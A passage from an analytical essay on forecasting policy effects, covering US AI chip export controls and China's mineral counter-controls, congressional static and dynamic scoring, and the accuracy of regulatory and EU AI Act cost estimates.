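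**Switching to Chinese chips.** In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. According to ChinaTalk's count, which uses Epoch AI data, Chinese customers acquired about 1.25 million of Huawei's two main AI chips between early 2024 and early 2026. If both figures were right, more than a million of those chips would have come from 2024 and the first months of 2026, which is hard to believe. Kessler's estimate looks too low, even allowing for the fact that he was talking about production capacity and that Huawei may have had a stock of parts bought abroad.

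Even the higher count is small compared with American production. In a defence of the controls for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, which is 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. A forecaster could therefore have badly underestimated the number of Huawei's chips and still been right that they would replace few of Nvidia's.

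### The rule on overseas data centres

In November 2026 the US government introduced a rule on renting out advanced chips abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and the Commerce Department issued it, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies with headquarters or parents in China, or in certain other countries, access to a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed can also come under the rule if their owner begins renting them to such companies.

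The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take more than a year to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Data centres that share work count as one, so a company can't divide a large training run among several to stay below the limit.

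The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 18 January 2027 (Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). Companies that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Framework.

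Some companies acted before the rules required them to. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) recounts that Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after American officials expressed concern. Mint reports that Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance, signed an American customer in September and wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. Some operators in Southeast Asia had also written contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed. They thought the policy might change, so their behaviour before November already reflected a possible ban.

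ChinaTalk estimates the rule's effect as a delay in computing power. A six-month delay means that China reaches a given amount of computing power six months later than it would have without the rule. For every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by a little more than a month. How much it stops depends on how many arrangements it covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much gets through anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule covers 95% of rented computing power, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and 30% of the rest gets through. The rule then stops

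0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 53%

and the delay is about six months, the figure in ChinaTalk's title. If half of the rest gets through instead, the rule stops 38% and the delay is a little over four months.

Each of these numbers depends on people's choices. The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping and video sites. ByteDance both runs such a system and trains advanced models, so the rule's effect depends on how BIS checks what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk points out that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States. Some industry officials told Mint that small operators with only Chinese customers might smuggle their chips into China. If they did, smuggled chips would replace some of the rented computing power, and the fall in renting would overstate how much China had lost.

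BIS's authority is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale, BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the House has passed such a bill. A Chinese company that expects a court or a trade deal to undo the rule has less reason to move to Huawei's chips now.

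### Do the controls work?

Supporters of export controls expect them to keep China behind by some number of months. Opponents, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, expect the controls to speed up China's development of its own chips.

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, but the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that this advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

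The conversion from computing power to months depends on how fast developers are advancing. If the amount they can effectively use grows by a factor of g each year, a lead of 16 times is worth

ln(16)/ln(g) years

This comes to 13 months if g is about 13, a growth rate that would have to include large gains from better training methods. If g were only 4.1, the annual growth that Kumar and Manning expect in computing power alone, the same lead would be worth almost two years. A forecast in months can therefore vary widely with g, even if everyone agrees on the number of chips.

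The gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) suggests it could reach nine months, and cites a report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases because it had lost access to chips. But American companies were also making distillation harder that autumn, so a wider gap in 2027 could be due to either change or both. Models on the market in November were trained before the new rule, so their scores do not reflect its effect.

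The forecast of faster substitution also has some support. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that developers were starting to train some models on Chinese chips, and noted a correlation between American controls and faster Chinese chip production. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, Huawei has said its next training chip will be ready in early 2027, about nine months ahead of schedule. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030.

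Both sides can be partly right, because "export controls" covers two kinds of restriction with opposite effects on Chinese chip makers. Banning sales of Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei more customers, while banning sales of advanced memory and chip-making machines stops Huawei from serving them. China was also pursuing self-sufficiency for its own reasons, and the United States had restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, so Huawei would probably have grown somewhat even without the 2022 chip controls.

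Neither forecast can be scored from the record alone, because each is about how the actual world differs from one without controls. The observed lead is about six months. If the lead would have been three months without controls, the controls have added three. If it would have been eight, because Chinese developers would have had less reason to economise, the controls have shortened it by two. The controls' effect on Chinese chip production can't be determined from the record either, because nobody has observed how much Huawei would have sold if its customers could have bought H100s.

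*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have than China in 2030 under looser and stricter export controls, and with slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production.

| | Slow growth in Chinese production | Fast growth in Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

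If the controls don't affect how fast Chinese production grows, stricter controls increase the American advantage in both columns. But opponents think strict controls would cause the fast growth. If they are right, the choice is between looser controls with slow growth and stricter controls with fast growth, and the American advantage is fivefold either way. The two sides could accept every number in the table and still disagree about the policy, because they disagree about how Chinese companies and officials would respond.

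In October, just before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's rented computing power to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews. If it is still 1 million then, the rule will likely be a reason for much of the shortfall. An analyst would still have to check how much of the missing 1.8 million had reached China as smuggled chips, moved to data centres in the United States or been replaced by Huawei chips.

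## How states answer technology controls with controls of their own

When a country loses access to foreign chips, its government can help companies find substitutes. It can also stop exports of something the other country needs, or tell its companies not to buy what the other country still offers. China has done both since the United States restricted chip sales in October 2022. Some forecasts from that time included neither response.

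Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that month by the American think tank CSIS, explained how the new rules cut China off from advanced chips, chip design software, and chip-making machines and their components. Allen also expected China to resist. Its companies were already hoarding machines, and they could set up shell companies, hack American firms, or buy extra chips for data centres abroad and smuggle them home. Shenzhen's local government was subsidising Chinese alternatives to American design software.

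Only one of Allen's warnings was about pressure China could put on other countries. He thought it might gain leverage in older types of chips, which washing machines and aircraft still use, because its share of the world's chip-making capacity had grown from 9% in 2011 to 16% in 2021. This came close to what happened, but he focused on factories, and China's strongest leverage turned out to be in raw materials. He didn't mention restrictions on minerals or the possibility that China would turn down American chips.

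In the forum post *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, Stephen Clare (writing as poppinfresh, 2022) treated the strength of China's response as a major uncertainty. He suggested that the controls might lead to a separate Chinese AI industry, make war more or less likely, or hamper cooperation on pandemics and climate change. He didn't mention that China might impose controls of its own. A commenter, aogara, guessed that the controls would slow Chinese AI by a few years and noted that the United States would lose influence as China came to depend on it less.

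Two forecasts are a small sample, and it would be unfair to expect anyone in 2022 to have predicted that China would restrict gallium. But a forecaster could have allowed for some chance that China would restrict something American companies needed.

### China's mineral controls

China's first mineral controls took effect in August 2023, ten months after the American rules. They required exporters to get a licence for gallium and germanium, metals used in specialised chips, infrared lenses and optical fibre. Gallium prices jumped and buyers hurried to find other suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

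| Start or announcement | Chinese measure | Likely trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | American and allied chip controls | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Wider American chip controls | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them | American tariffs | In force |
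| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Tariffs and a wider American export blacklist | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's December 2024 minerals ban is its clearest response to chip controls. China announced it the day after the United States widened its restrictions on chip technology, and both VOA, the American state broadcaster, and The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* describe it as retaliation. China's April 2025 controls followed President Trump's worldwide tariffs, so an analyst who attributed them to the chip rules would overstate the harm those rules caused.

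It is harder to tell what prompted China's October 2025 controls. Ten days earlier, the United States had issued the *Affiliates Rule*, which extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed companies, but the two countries were also fighting over tariffs. The rule probably contributed, because the United States agreed to delay it as part of the truce that followed. Official explanations don't establish the cause. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, cites a Chinese trade researcher as saying that China's controls protect national security and stabilise expectations.

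China also tried to control trade outside its borders in October 2025. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product from a third country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. The United States had long applied a similar rule to foreign chips made with American technology. Trump responded to China's rule by threatening a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

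Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) explains that China suspended its October controls and its ban on mineral exports to the United States in two notices, so the two suspensions expire on different dates.

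Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. On 9 November China extended the first until 10 January 2027. A week later the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The ministry still extended the second suspension on 24 November, until 27 January. The next day the United States announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods, and China said it reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

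Exports remain restricted while the ban is suspended. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that exporters still need ordinary licences and that China still bans exports for American military use. The seven rare earths restricted in April 2025 also still require licences. An analyst who assumed the truce restored the rules of 2022 would overestimate trade.

### Limits on buying American chips

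By November 2025, China had also banned its biggest technology companies from acquiring Nvidia's AI chips, according to *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (Tom's Hardware). When the United States began to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in early 2026, China's limits on purchases became the main obstacle to those sales.

In July, Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some Nvidia H200 chips if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries came in August, but James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

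By November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong warehouses until they were permitted to enter the mainland, and several large companies had received only about 10,000 each. The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs*, citing Reuters, also reports that the asking price of a server with eight H200s in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, to about $900,000, so low demand doesn't explain the stockpile. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related licensed chips to China, but didn't explain why.

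With both governments setting limits, legal imports to the mainland can't exceed the smallest of three numbers:

imports ≤ min(American allowance, Chinese allowance, quantity companies want)

The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers. If each were allowed 100,000 chips, the American limit would be a million, while Beijing's reported limit was below 200,000. An analyst who assumed that companies would buy everything the United States allowed would predict at least five times as many mainland imports as Beijing would let in. If the United States then halved its allowance to 500,000, imports would not change, because the American limit would still be higher than Beijing's.

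It's unclear how far these limits are retaliation. The reported reasons include cybersecurity and protecting Chinese chip makers. Beijing also kept restricting the H200 after the United States allowed it, which fits industrial policy better than retaliation. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing relaxed the limits in July to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training, while still aiming for self-sufficiency. The motive matters for forecasting because China would have reason to drop a purely retaliatory limit once the United States relaxed its own controls, but would probably keep one that protects Huawei's sales.

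### Why forecasts leave retaliation out

Forecasters had few cases to learn from. In 2010 Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for several weeks, but that was during a dispute over islands rather than technology. In 2019, after the United States restricted sales to Huawei, Xi visited a rare-earth magnet factory and Chinese media hinted at an export ban, but China didn't impose one. A forecaster who relied on this record would have expected China to threaten controls but not impose them.

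A few cases without retaliation are weak evidence that a country won't retaliate in the future. Suppose a government has only protested in response to three foreign controls. If it had a 63% chance of retaliating each time, independently, it would still have a 5% chance of never retaliating, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. Three cases without retaliation therefore can't rule out, at the usual 5% level, that retaliation is more likely than not.

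A government may also have reasons to wait before using its leverage. China already dominated gallium production in 2022, but it was still buying chip-making machines abroad, and an early mineral ban might have led suppliers' governments to cut off those machines sooner. It also needed laws and officials to run a licensing system, and its general export control law had taken effect only in December 2020. China's restraint during this period was a poor guide to how it would act once it had better legal tools and less to lose from retaliation.

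Cost estimates are more likely to omit retaliation because each agency usually estimates what its own rule will cost the companies that must comply with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. An American company that uses antimony in flame retardants doesn't have to comply with that rule, but it may lose a supplier if China retaliates. A U.S. agency's estimate can easily leave out that loss because it results from a decision by the Chinese government.

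Specialisation has a similar effect among independent analysts. Someone who studies chips will easily imagine a Chinese company redesigning or smuggling one. To foresee the mineral ban, she would also have to consider what goods unrelated to AI American industry buys from China.

### When retaliation is likely

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman proposed a theory of *weaponized interdependence* that helps identify which states can retaliate. Many international networks depend on a few central points, such as the system banks use to exchange payment messages. A state with authority over a central point can use it to gather information about others (the *panopticon effect*) or to cut them off (the *chokepoint effect*). The state also needs laws and institutions that let it give orders to the companies involved.

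Their main examples were finance and the internet, where the United States was especially powerful. The same reasoning applies to American chip controls and to China's position in minerals. The Straits Times, citing US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, puts China's share of world production at 99% for primary low-purity gallium, about 80% for natural graphite and 36% for mined antimony. China also produces 94% of the world's permanent magnets, according to an International Energy Agency figure in Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*.

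These shares suggest which controls would hurt most. If China stops selling antimony to the United States, American buyers can bid for the 64% mined elsewhere, while other customers switch to Chinese supplies. The ban would raise costs and reroute trade more than it would create a shortage. Other countries produce almost no gallium, so buyers cut off by China would need stocks, recycled metal or resale through a third country. A rule on foreign resale, like the one China announced in October 2025, therefore matters most for materials such as gallium.

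Production shares alone can overstate or understate a state's leverage. A factory that uses little of a metal can run for a long time on a small stock. But after the April 2025 restrictions, Ford had to shut the Chicago plant that made the Explorer because it had run out of magnets, which were a tiny part of the car's price.

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that states that expect frequent conflict with each other readily use economic sanctions but win few concessions, because the target worries that giving way will weaken it in the next dispute. This fits the United States and China, each of which expects the other to use any new dependence against it. Forecasters should therefore expect more retaliation between them than between allies, and should not expect a single round of controls to end the dispute.

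Drezner later found (2003) that many sanctions disputes end at the threat stage, and that these tend to produce larger concessions than disputes that reach sanctions. If a government believes a threat, it has reason to give way before the other side acts. Records of imposed sanctions leave out these successes, much as records of companies' exits leave out threats to leave that got a bill changed. A year without Chinese counter-controls might mean that China was unwilling to act, or that American officials dropped plans for new rules because they expected China to retaliate.

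China's response in November 2026 fits this account fairly well. China had enough control over minerals to hurt American manufacturers, but using it then would have ended a truce that also kept tariffs down. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Trump was Xi's best option for stopping further chip controls. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, other analysts said Beijing was ready to answer new restrictions in kind. These views are compatible if China's restraint depends on what it expects from the Miami meeting.

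### What counter-controls cost China

China has so far lost little revenue by restricting rare-earth exports, although some people doubt that forecasters need to account for retaliation for long, because the restricting country loses sales. In the first half of 2026, the volume of China's exports of rare-earth ore and metals fell by 6.4% from a year earlier, but their value rose by 61.1%, to $308.3 million, according to ANI's *China Rare Earth Export Value Jumps 61.1% in H1 2026* (2026). The average price therefore rose by about 72%. A change in which elements buyers ordered could explain part of that increase, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the controls.

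The revenue at stake is also small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in a single quarter of 2026, nearly eight times what China earned from rare-earth ore and metals in half a year. The rare-earth figure excludes magnets, which are worth more, but the comparison shows how little revenue a country may have to risk to threaten much larger industries. China may lose more from retaliation, such as the 100% tariff that Trump threatened.

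Over the long run, a more serious drawback of export controls is that buyers look for other suppliers. China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths around 2010. Its cut-off of exports to Japan and high prices encouraged mining elsewhere, and its share is now about 69%. But other countries have been much slower to build magnet factories, and China still makes 94% of rare-earth magnets. A carmaker gains little from a new mine elsewhere if the ore still has to go to China for processing.

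Diversification can be slow, as it has been for gallium. China's share of gallium production was 99% in 2024 and still 99% in 2025, more than two years after it began to require export licences. When China suspended its export ban in November 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that no Western project was likely to reach a large scale within a year. The production shares don't include new plants under construction, and buyers may already have found ways to use less gallium. But a forecaster can't assume that diversification will cancel the effects of a counter-control within two or three years.

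Suspensions can slow diversification further. An investor who expects China to resume cheap exports may not want to fund a gallium plant that those exports would make unprofitable. Manufacturers, however, have a reason to stock up while the suspension lasts. Much as with Lucas's temporary tax credit, the expected end date affects what people buy now. Two-month extensions give buyers little time to stock up and leave investors uncertain.

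Another objection, which the record partly supports, is that states use counter-controls as bargaining tools and never fully apply them. China suspended the October 2025 package within a month, so an analyst who expected it to cut off foreign manufacturers for a year would have been badly wrong. But the threat seems to have contributed to the delay of the Affiliates Rule. A forecast of that rule's effects that assumed it would stay in force would also have been wrong.

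China can also use its licensing system selectively without announcing a new ban. Its magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that it limited shipments to the United States and, from January, to Japan. In August the United States received 512 tonnes, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July, according to *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (MiningMX, 2026). Weaker American demand could explain some of the fall, so these figures alone don't show how many licences China refused.

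A forecaster can include retaliation without predicting exactly what a government will restrict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new chip control would delay Chinese developers by six months if it stayed in force. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that China answers with a mineral ban, and if it does, a 50% chance that the United States withdraws the control before it has any effect. The control then has a 20% chance of being withdrawn because of the ban, and the expected delay falls to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 months.

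That correction to the benefit is modest, but the correction to the cost may be much larger, because an estimate that ignores retaliation puts the cost of lost minerals at zero. If a ban would cost American manufacturers $5 billion (also an invented figure), a 40% chance of a ban adds $2 billion to the expected cost of the chip control. The forecaster should count only the extra chance of a ban that the control creates, since China might also impose one in response to tariffs.

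## Deciding how much response to count: static and dynamic scoring

No forecaster can include every response to a policy, so she has to decide which ones to count. Two agencies in the US Congress make this decision regularly. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how bills will affect the federal budget, and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate how tax bills will affect revenue. Legislators call these estimates *scores*.

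Scores differ in how much response they count. A *static estimate* assumes that nobody changes behaviour. A *conventional estimate* includes responses by individuals and firms but holds the total size of the economy fixed. A *dynamic estimate* also includes changes in economy-wide quantities, such as output and interest rates, and their effects on the budget.

The agencies' conventional estimates, often mislabeled static, allow for some changes in behavior. The Joint Committee on Taxation notes that its staff have counted taxpayers' likely responses for more than 25 years. If Congress raised the tax on cigars, the staff would assume that people would buy fewer cigars and perhaps more cigarettes. They hold only gross national product, the total income of the country's residents, fixed. Spending can move between industries or years as long as the total stays the same. CBO's *Dynamic Analysis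 at the U.S. Congressional Budget Office* gives a similar account of the agency's own estimates, which allow for changes in how many people claim a benefit.

Both agencies compare a bill with a *baseline*, a forecast of the budget under existing law, so a score is an effect forecast. Joint Committee on Taxation (2019) uses the tax cuts of 2003 as an example. CBO had forecast revenue of $2,054 billion for 2004 without the cuts, and the Joint Committee's staff estimated that the cuts would lower it to $1,906 billion. Actual revenue was $1,880 billion, $98 billion more than in 2003, so someone comparing the two years might have concluded that the cuts had raised revenue. The forecast of total revenue was close, but errors in the baseline and in the estimated effect could have cancelled out.

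### From static to dynamic in two tax changes

The tax on capital gains, the profits from selling shares and other assets, shows how wrong a static estimate can be. The top American rate rose from 20% in 1986 to 28% in 1987. The Joint Committee on Taxation gives these figures for the years around the change.

| Year | Gains on assets sold | Average tax rate | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $172 billion | 15.4% | $26 billion |
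| 1986 | $328 billion | 16.1% | $53 billion |
| 1987 | $148 billion | 22.7% | $34 billion |

An analyst who applied the 1987 average rate to the gains of 1986 would have forecast $74 billion of capital gains tax, more than twice the actual amount. People owe this tax only when they sell, so many sold in 1986 to get the lower rate. If she had started from the gains of 1985, she would have forecast $39 billion, still 16% too high. Other events, such as the stock market crash of October 1987, may explain some of the remaining error.

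Forecasters who agree to count a response can still disagree about its size. Around 1990, the US administration and the Joint Committee's staff both assumed that people would sell more assets if Congress cut the capital gains rate. The administration thought the extra sales would more than pay for the cut. The Joint Committee's staff expected a surge at first and then a smaller lasting increase, which would recover much but not all of the lost revenue.

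The large tax and spending bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 is a clear example of how a dynamic estimate differs from a conventional one. The figures below combine CBO's estimates reported in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* and the American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO's Dynamic Score of the OBBBA*.

| Effect on deficits, 2025 to 2034 | Amount |
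|---|---|
| Conventional estimate, without interest | +$2.4 trillion |
| Interest on the extra borrowing | +$551 billion |
| Feedback from the economy, without interest | −$85 billion |
| Feedback from the economy through interest costs | +$517 billion |
| Dynamic total | +$3.4 trillion |

CBO expected the bill to raise output by an average of 0.5% over the decade, which would bring in some revenue. But it also expected the interest rate on ten-year government bonds to rise by 0.14 percentage points. Even a small rise in rates is expensive because the government regularly refinances its old debt. The dynamic estimate put the cost of the tax cut $432 billion higher than the static estimate did, although people often expect dynamic estimates to make tax cuts look cheaper.

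Conventional figures can also cause confusion, because some people add interest to them and others don't. Two people can quote $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion for the House bill without disagreeing about how anyone will behave, since only the larger figure includes interest. CBO (2026) explains that its conventional estimate of the revised bill, which became law in July 2025, left out both interest and feedback from the economy, as all such estimates do.

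### For and against dynamic scoring

Gravelle's *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* reports that supporters of dynamic scoring argue it estimates a bill's cost more accurately. If a bill is large enough to change how much people work or invest, holding output fixed introduces an error the forecaster already knows about. CBO has accepted that counting these effects on output may sometimes make an estimate more likely to be accurate.

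One argument against dynamic scoring is that the extra work is usually wasted, because most bills have no significant effect on the whole economy. In 2019 the Joint Committee had 20 economists with doctorates working on revenue estimates, and its staff could not have built a model of the economy for each of the about 6,600 requests they had answered during the previous two-year Congress.

Dynamic estimates also depend on more assumptions. For a tax cut, the economist has to decide how much more people will work, how the central bank will react and how the government will eventually stop its debt from growing. The last of these raises Lucas's problem again, because households that expect higher taxes later will save more now than households that expect cuts in public services, and the bill doesn't specify which will happen. Legislators who dislike a result can reasonably ask for different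 assumptions, and a model with many assumptions gives them many chances to do so.

The House has changed its rules on dynamic scoring several times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring for Tax Legislation* (2025), a 2003 House rule required an analysis of the economic effects of tax bills, or a statement of why the staff couldn't calculate them. In 2015 the House began to require a single figure for the feedback. It suspended that rule in 2019 and restored it in 2023. The figure is still not part of the official revenue estimate. This seems a sensible compromise, because legislators can see the feedback but the official comparison between bills doesn't depend on it.

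### Predicted and actual costs of US regulations

Regulators face the same choice when they estimate what a rule will cost. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual direct costs of 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three. The other 11 estimates were about right or impossible to classify.

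The working-paper version, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), counted an estimate as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it or within the range the agency had given. The two main American agencies in the sample, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, overestimated the cost per unit of pollution removed about as often as they underestimated it. They overestimated total costs mainly because the rules removed less pollution than they had expected.

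Some of the errors came from not anticipating how people would adapt. When American regulators set a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle in the 1970s, they expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. The farmers found ways to reduce the effect on their herds and destroyed only three. Power companies also cut sulphur dioxide more cheaply than analysts had expected. The analysts had assumed that older boilers could burn a mixture with no more than 5% low-sulphur coal, but some plants experimented and found that they could use 40%.

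Incomplete compliance also lowers costs, but it reduces a rule's benefits as well. After a 1976 rule on coke ovens, which make fuel for steel production, companies spent far less than the workplace safety agency had forecast, mainly because many had not fully complied. Harrington and colleagues count this as an overestimate of cost, but the agency overestimated the benefits too, because workers did not get all the protection it had expected.

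Many errors had causes unrelated to how companies responded. The forecasts for sulphur dioxide missed about two million tons of reductions that would have happened without the rule, partly because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. Agencies also softened some rules late in the process without updating the cost estimates. Industry, which complains loudly when an agency's estimate is too low, has little reason to challenge one that is too high.

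The sample is also unrepresentative, because researchers can study only rules with good data. Of the 25 rules in the working paper, eight used market incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Regulators had overestimated the costs of seven of those eight. Companies under a permit system can choose the cheapest way to cut pollution, so a forecaster who assumes they will use one particular method will tend to overestimate the cost.

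The comparison leaves out indirect costs such as discouraged investment. Harrington and colleagues cite economy-wide models from 1990 in which the long-run cost of regulation to society was 30–50% higher than companies' direct spending. Agencies don't usually run such models for single rules, and nobody has tested the models against actual outcomes. So even if agencies tend to overestimate direct costs, they may not overestimate the full cost.

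Later reviews give weaker support to the same conclusion. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) makes 34 comparisons between predicted and actual effects across nine new case studies. The results suggest a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 studies of 13 environmental rules. It found that companies complied in substantially different ways from those the agency expected for nearly 70% of the rules. Only a few of the studies measured total costs, and 11 of the 28 were about the sulphur dioxide programme.

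The finding about methods of compliance matters most for AI policy, because developers also have several ways to comply with a compute threshold or avoid it.

### What the AI Act was supposed to cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it published an impact assessment that drew on a study by outside consultants. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how much time companies would spend meeting the new requirements and what that time would cost. DataGuidance, a legal information service, summarises the result as about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the total investment in it.

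That July, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) claimed that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal. The estimate made headlines, and CEPS, the think tank that had led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

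CEPS thought Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by a high estimate of all AI investment in Europe. But the main duties applied only to high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets into a school. CEPS had assumed these were 10% of all AI systems, and the Commission expected 5–15%. If high-risk systems cost as much as others on average, the same calculation gives about €3 billion over five years at 10%, and €1.6–4.7 billion across the Commission's range. CEPS added that even this would be too high, because companies already do some of the required work, such as checking their systems' accuracy.

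CEPS was defending its own study, but it was right that Mueller had applied the cost to far too many systems. Mueller had a better point about *quality management systems*, the internal procedures that the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI. CEPS's study estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff said they had left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had one. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if this was true, the Act would favour established companies over new ones. A start-up without such a system has to pay the full cost, so its decision about entering the market depends on that cost rather than the average company's.

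Despite the tenfold gap, neither figure counts any response to the law. Both multiply a cost per product by a fixed number of products, which assumes that no company drops a product or redesigns it to avoid the high-risk category. Subtracting the work that companies already do corrects the baseline but doesn't account for a response. ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) acknowledges in its summary that the €31 billion excludes deterred investment, slower adoption of digital technology and the emigration of entrepreneurs. The figure is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that investment will fall by almost 20%. If investment did fall that much and compliance costs fell in proportion, companies would spend about €25 billion on compliance, and Europe would also lose the value of the abandoned projects.

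The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* shows that an analyst can count more of the response. Its model has separate steps for firms that leave the market or never enter it, costs that firms pass on to customers, and cuts in research. It also estimates how regulation could change consumers' trust in AI, and how this would affect data sharing and productivity. These steps need many more assumptions than the European figures, but readers can at least see and dispute them.

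Claims about savings need the same scrutiny. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package the Commission proposed in 2025, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, most of them by 16 months. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, estimates in The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that complying with the Act costs €3.3 billion a year. A static estimate of the savings might be this annual cost multiplied by the length of the delay, or €4.4 billion.

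Counting the full €3.3 billion as savings would be too high, because that figure is for the whole Act and the Omnibus postponed only part of it. Companies that had already prepared cannot get their money back, and those that had not will still have to pay the set-up costs later. Some might also stop preparing because they expect another postponement, or launch high-risk products before the duties begin. A fair account of the savings would include the protection that people lose during the delay.

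### Fifty firms and one rule

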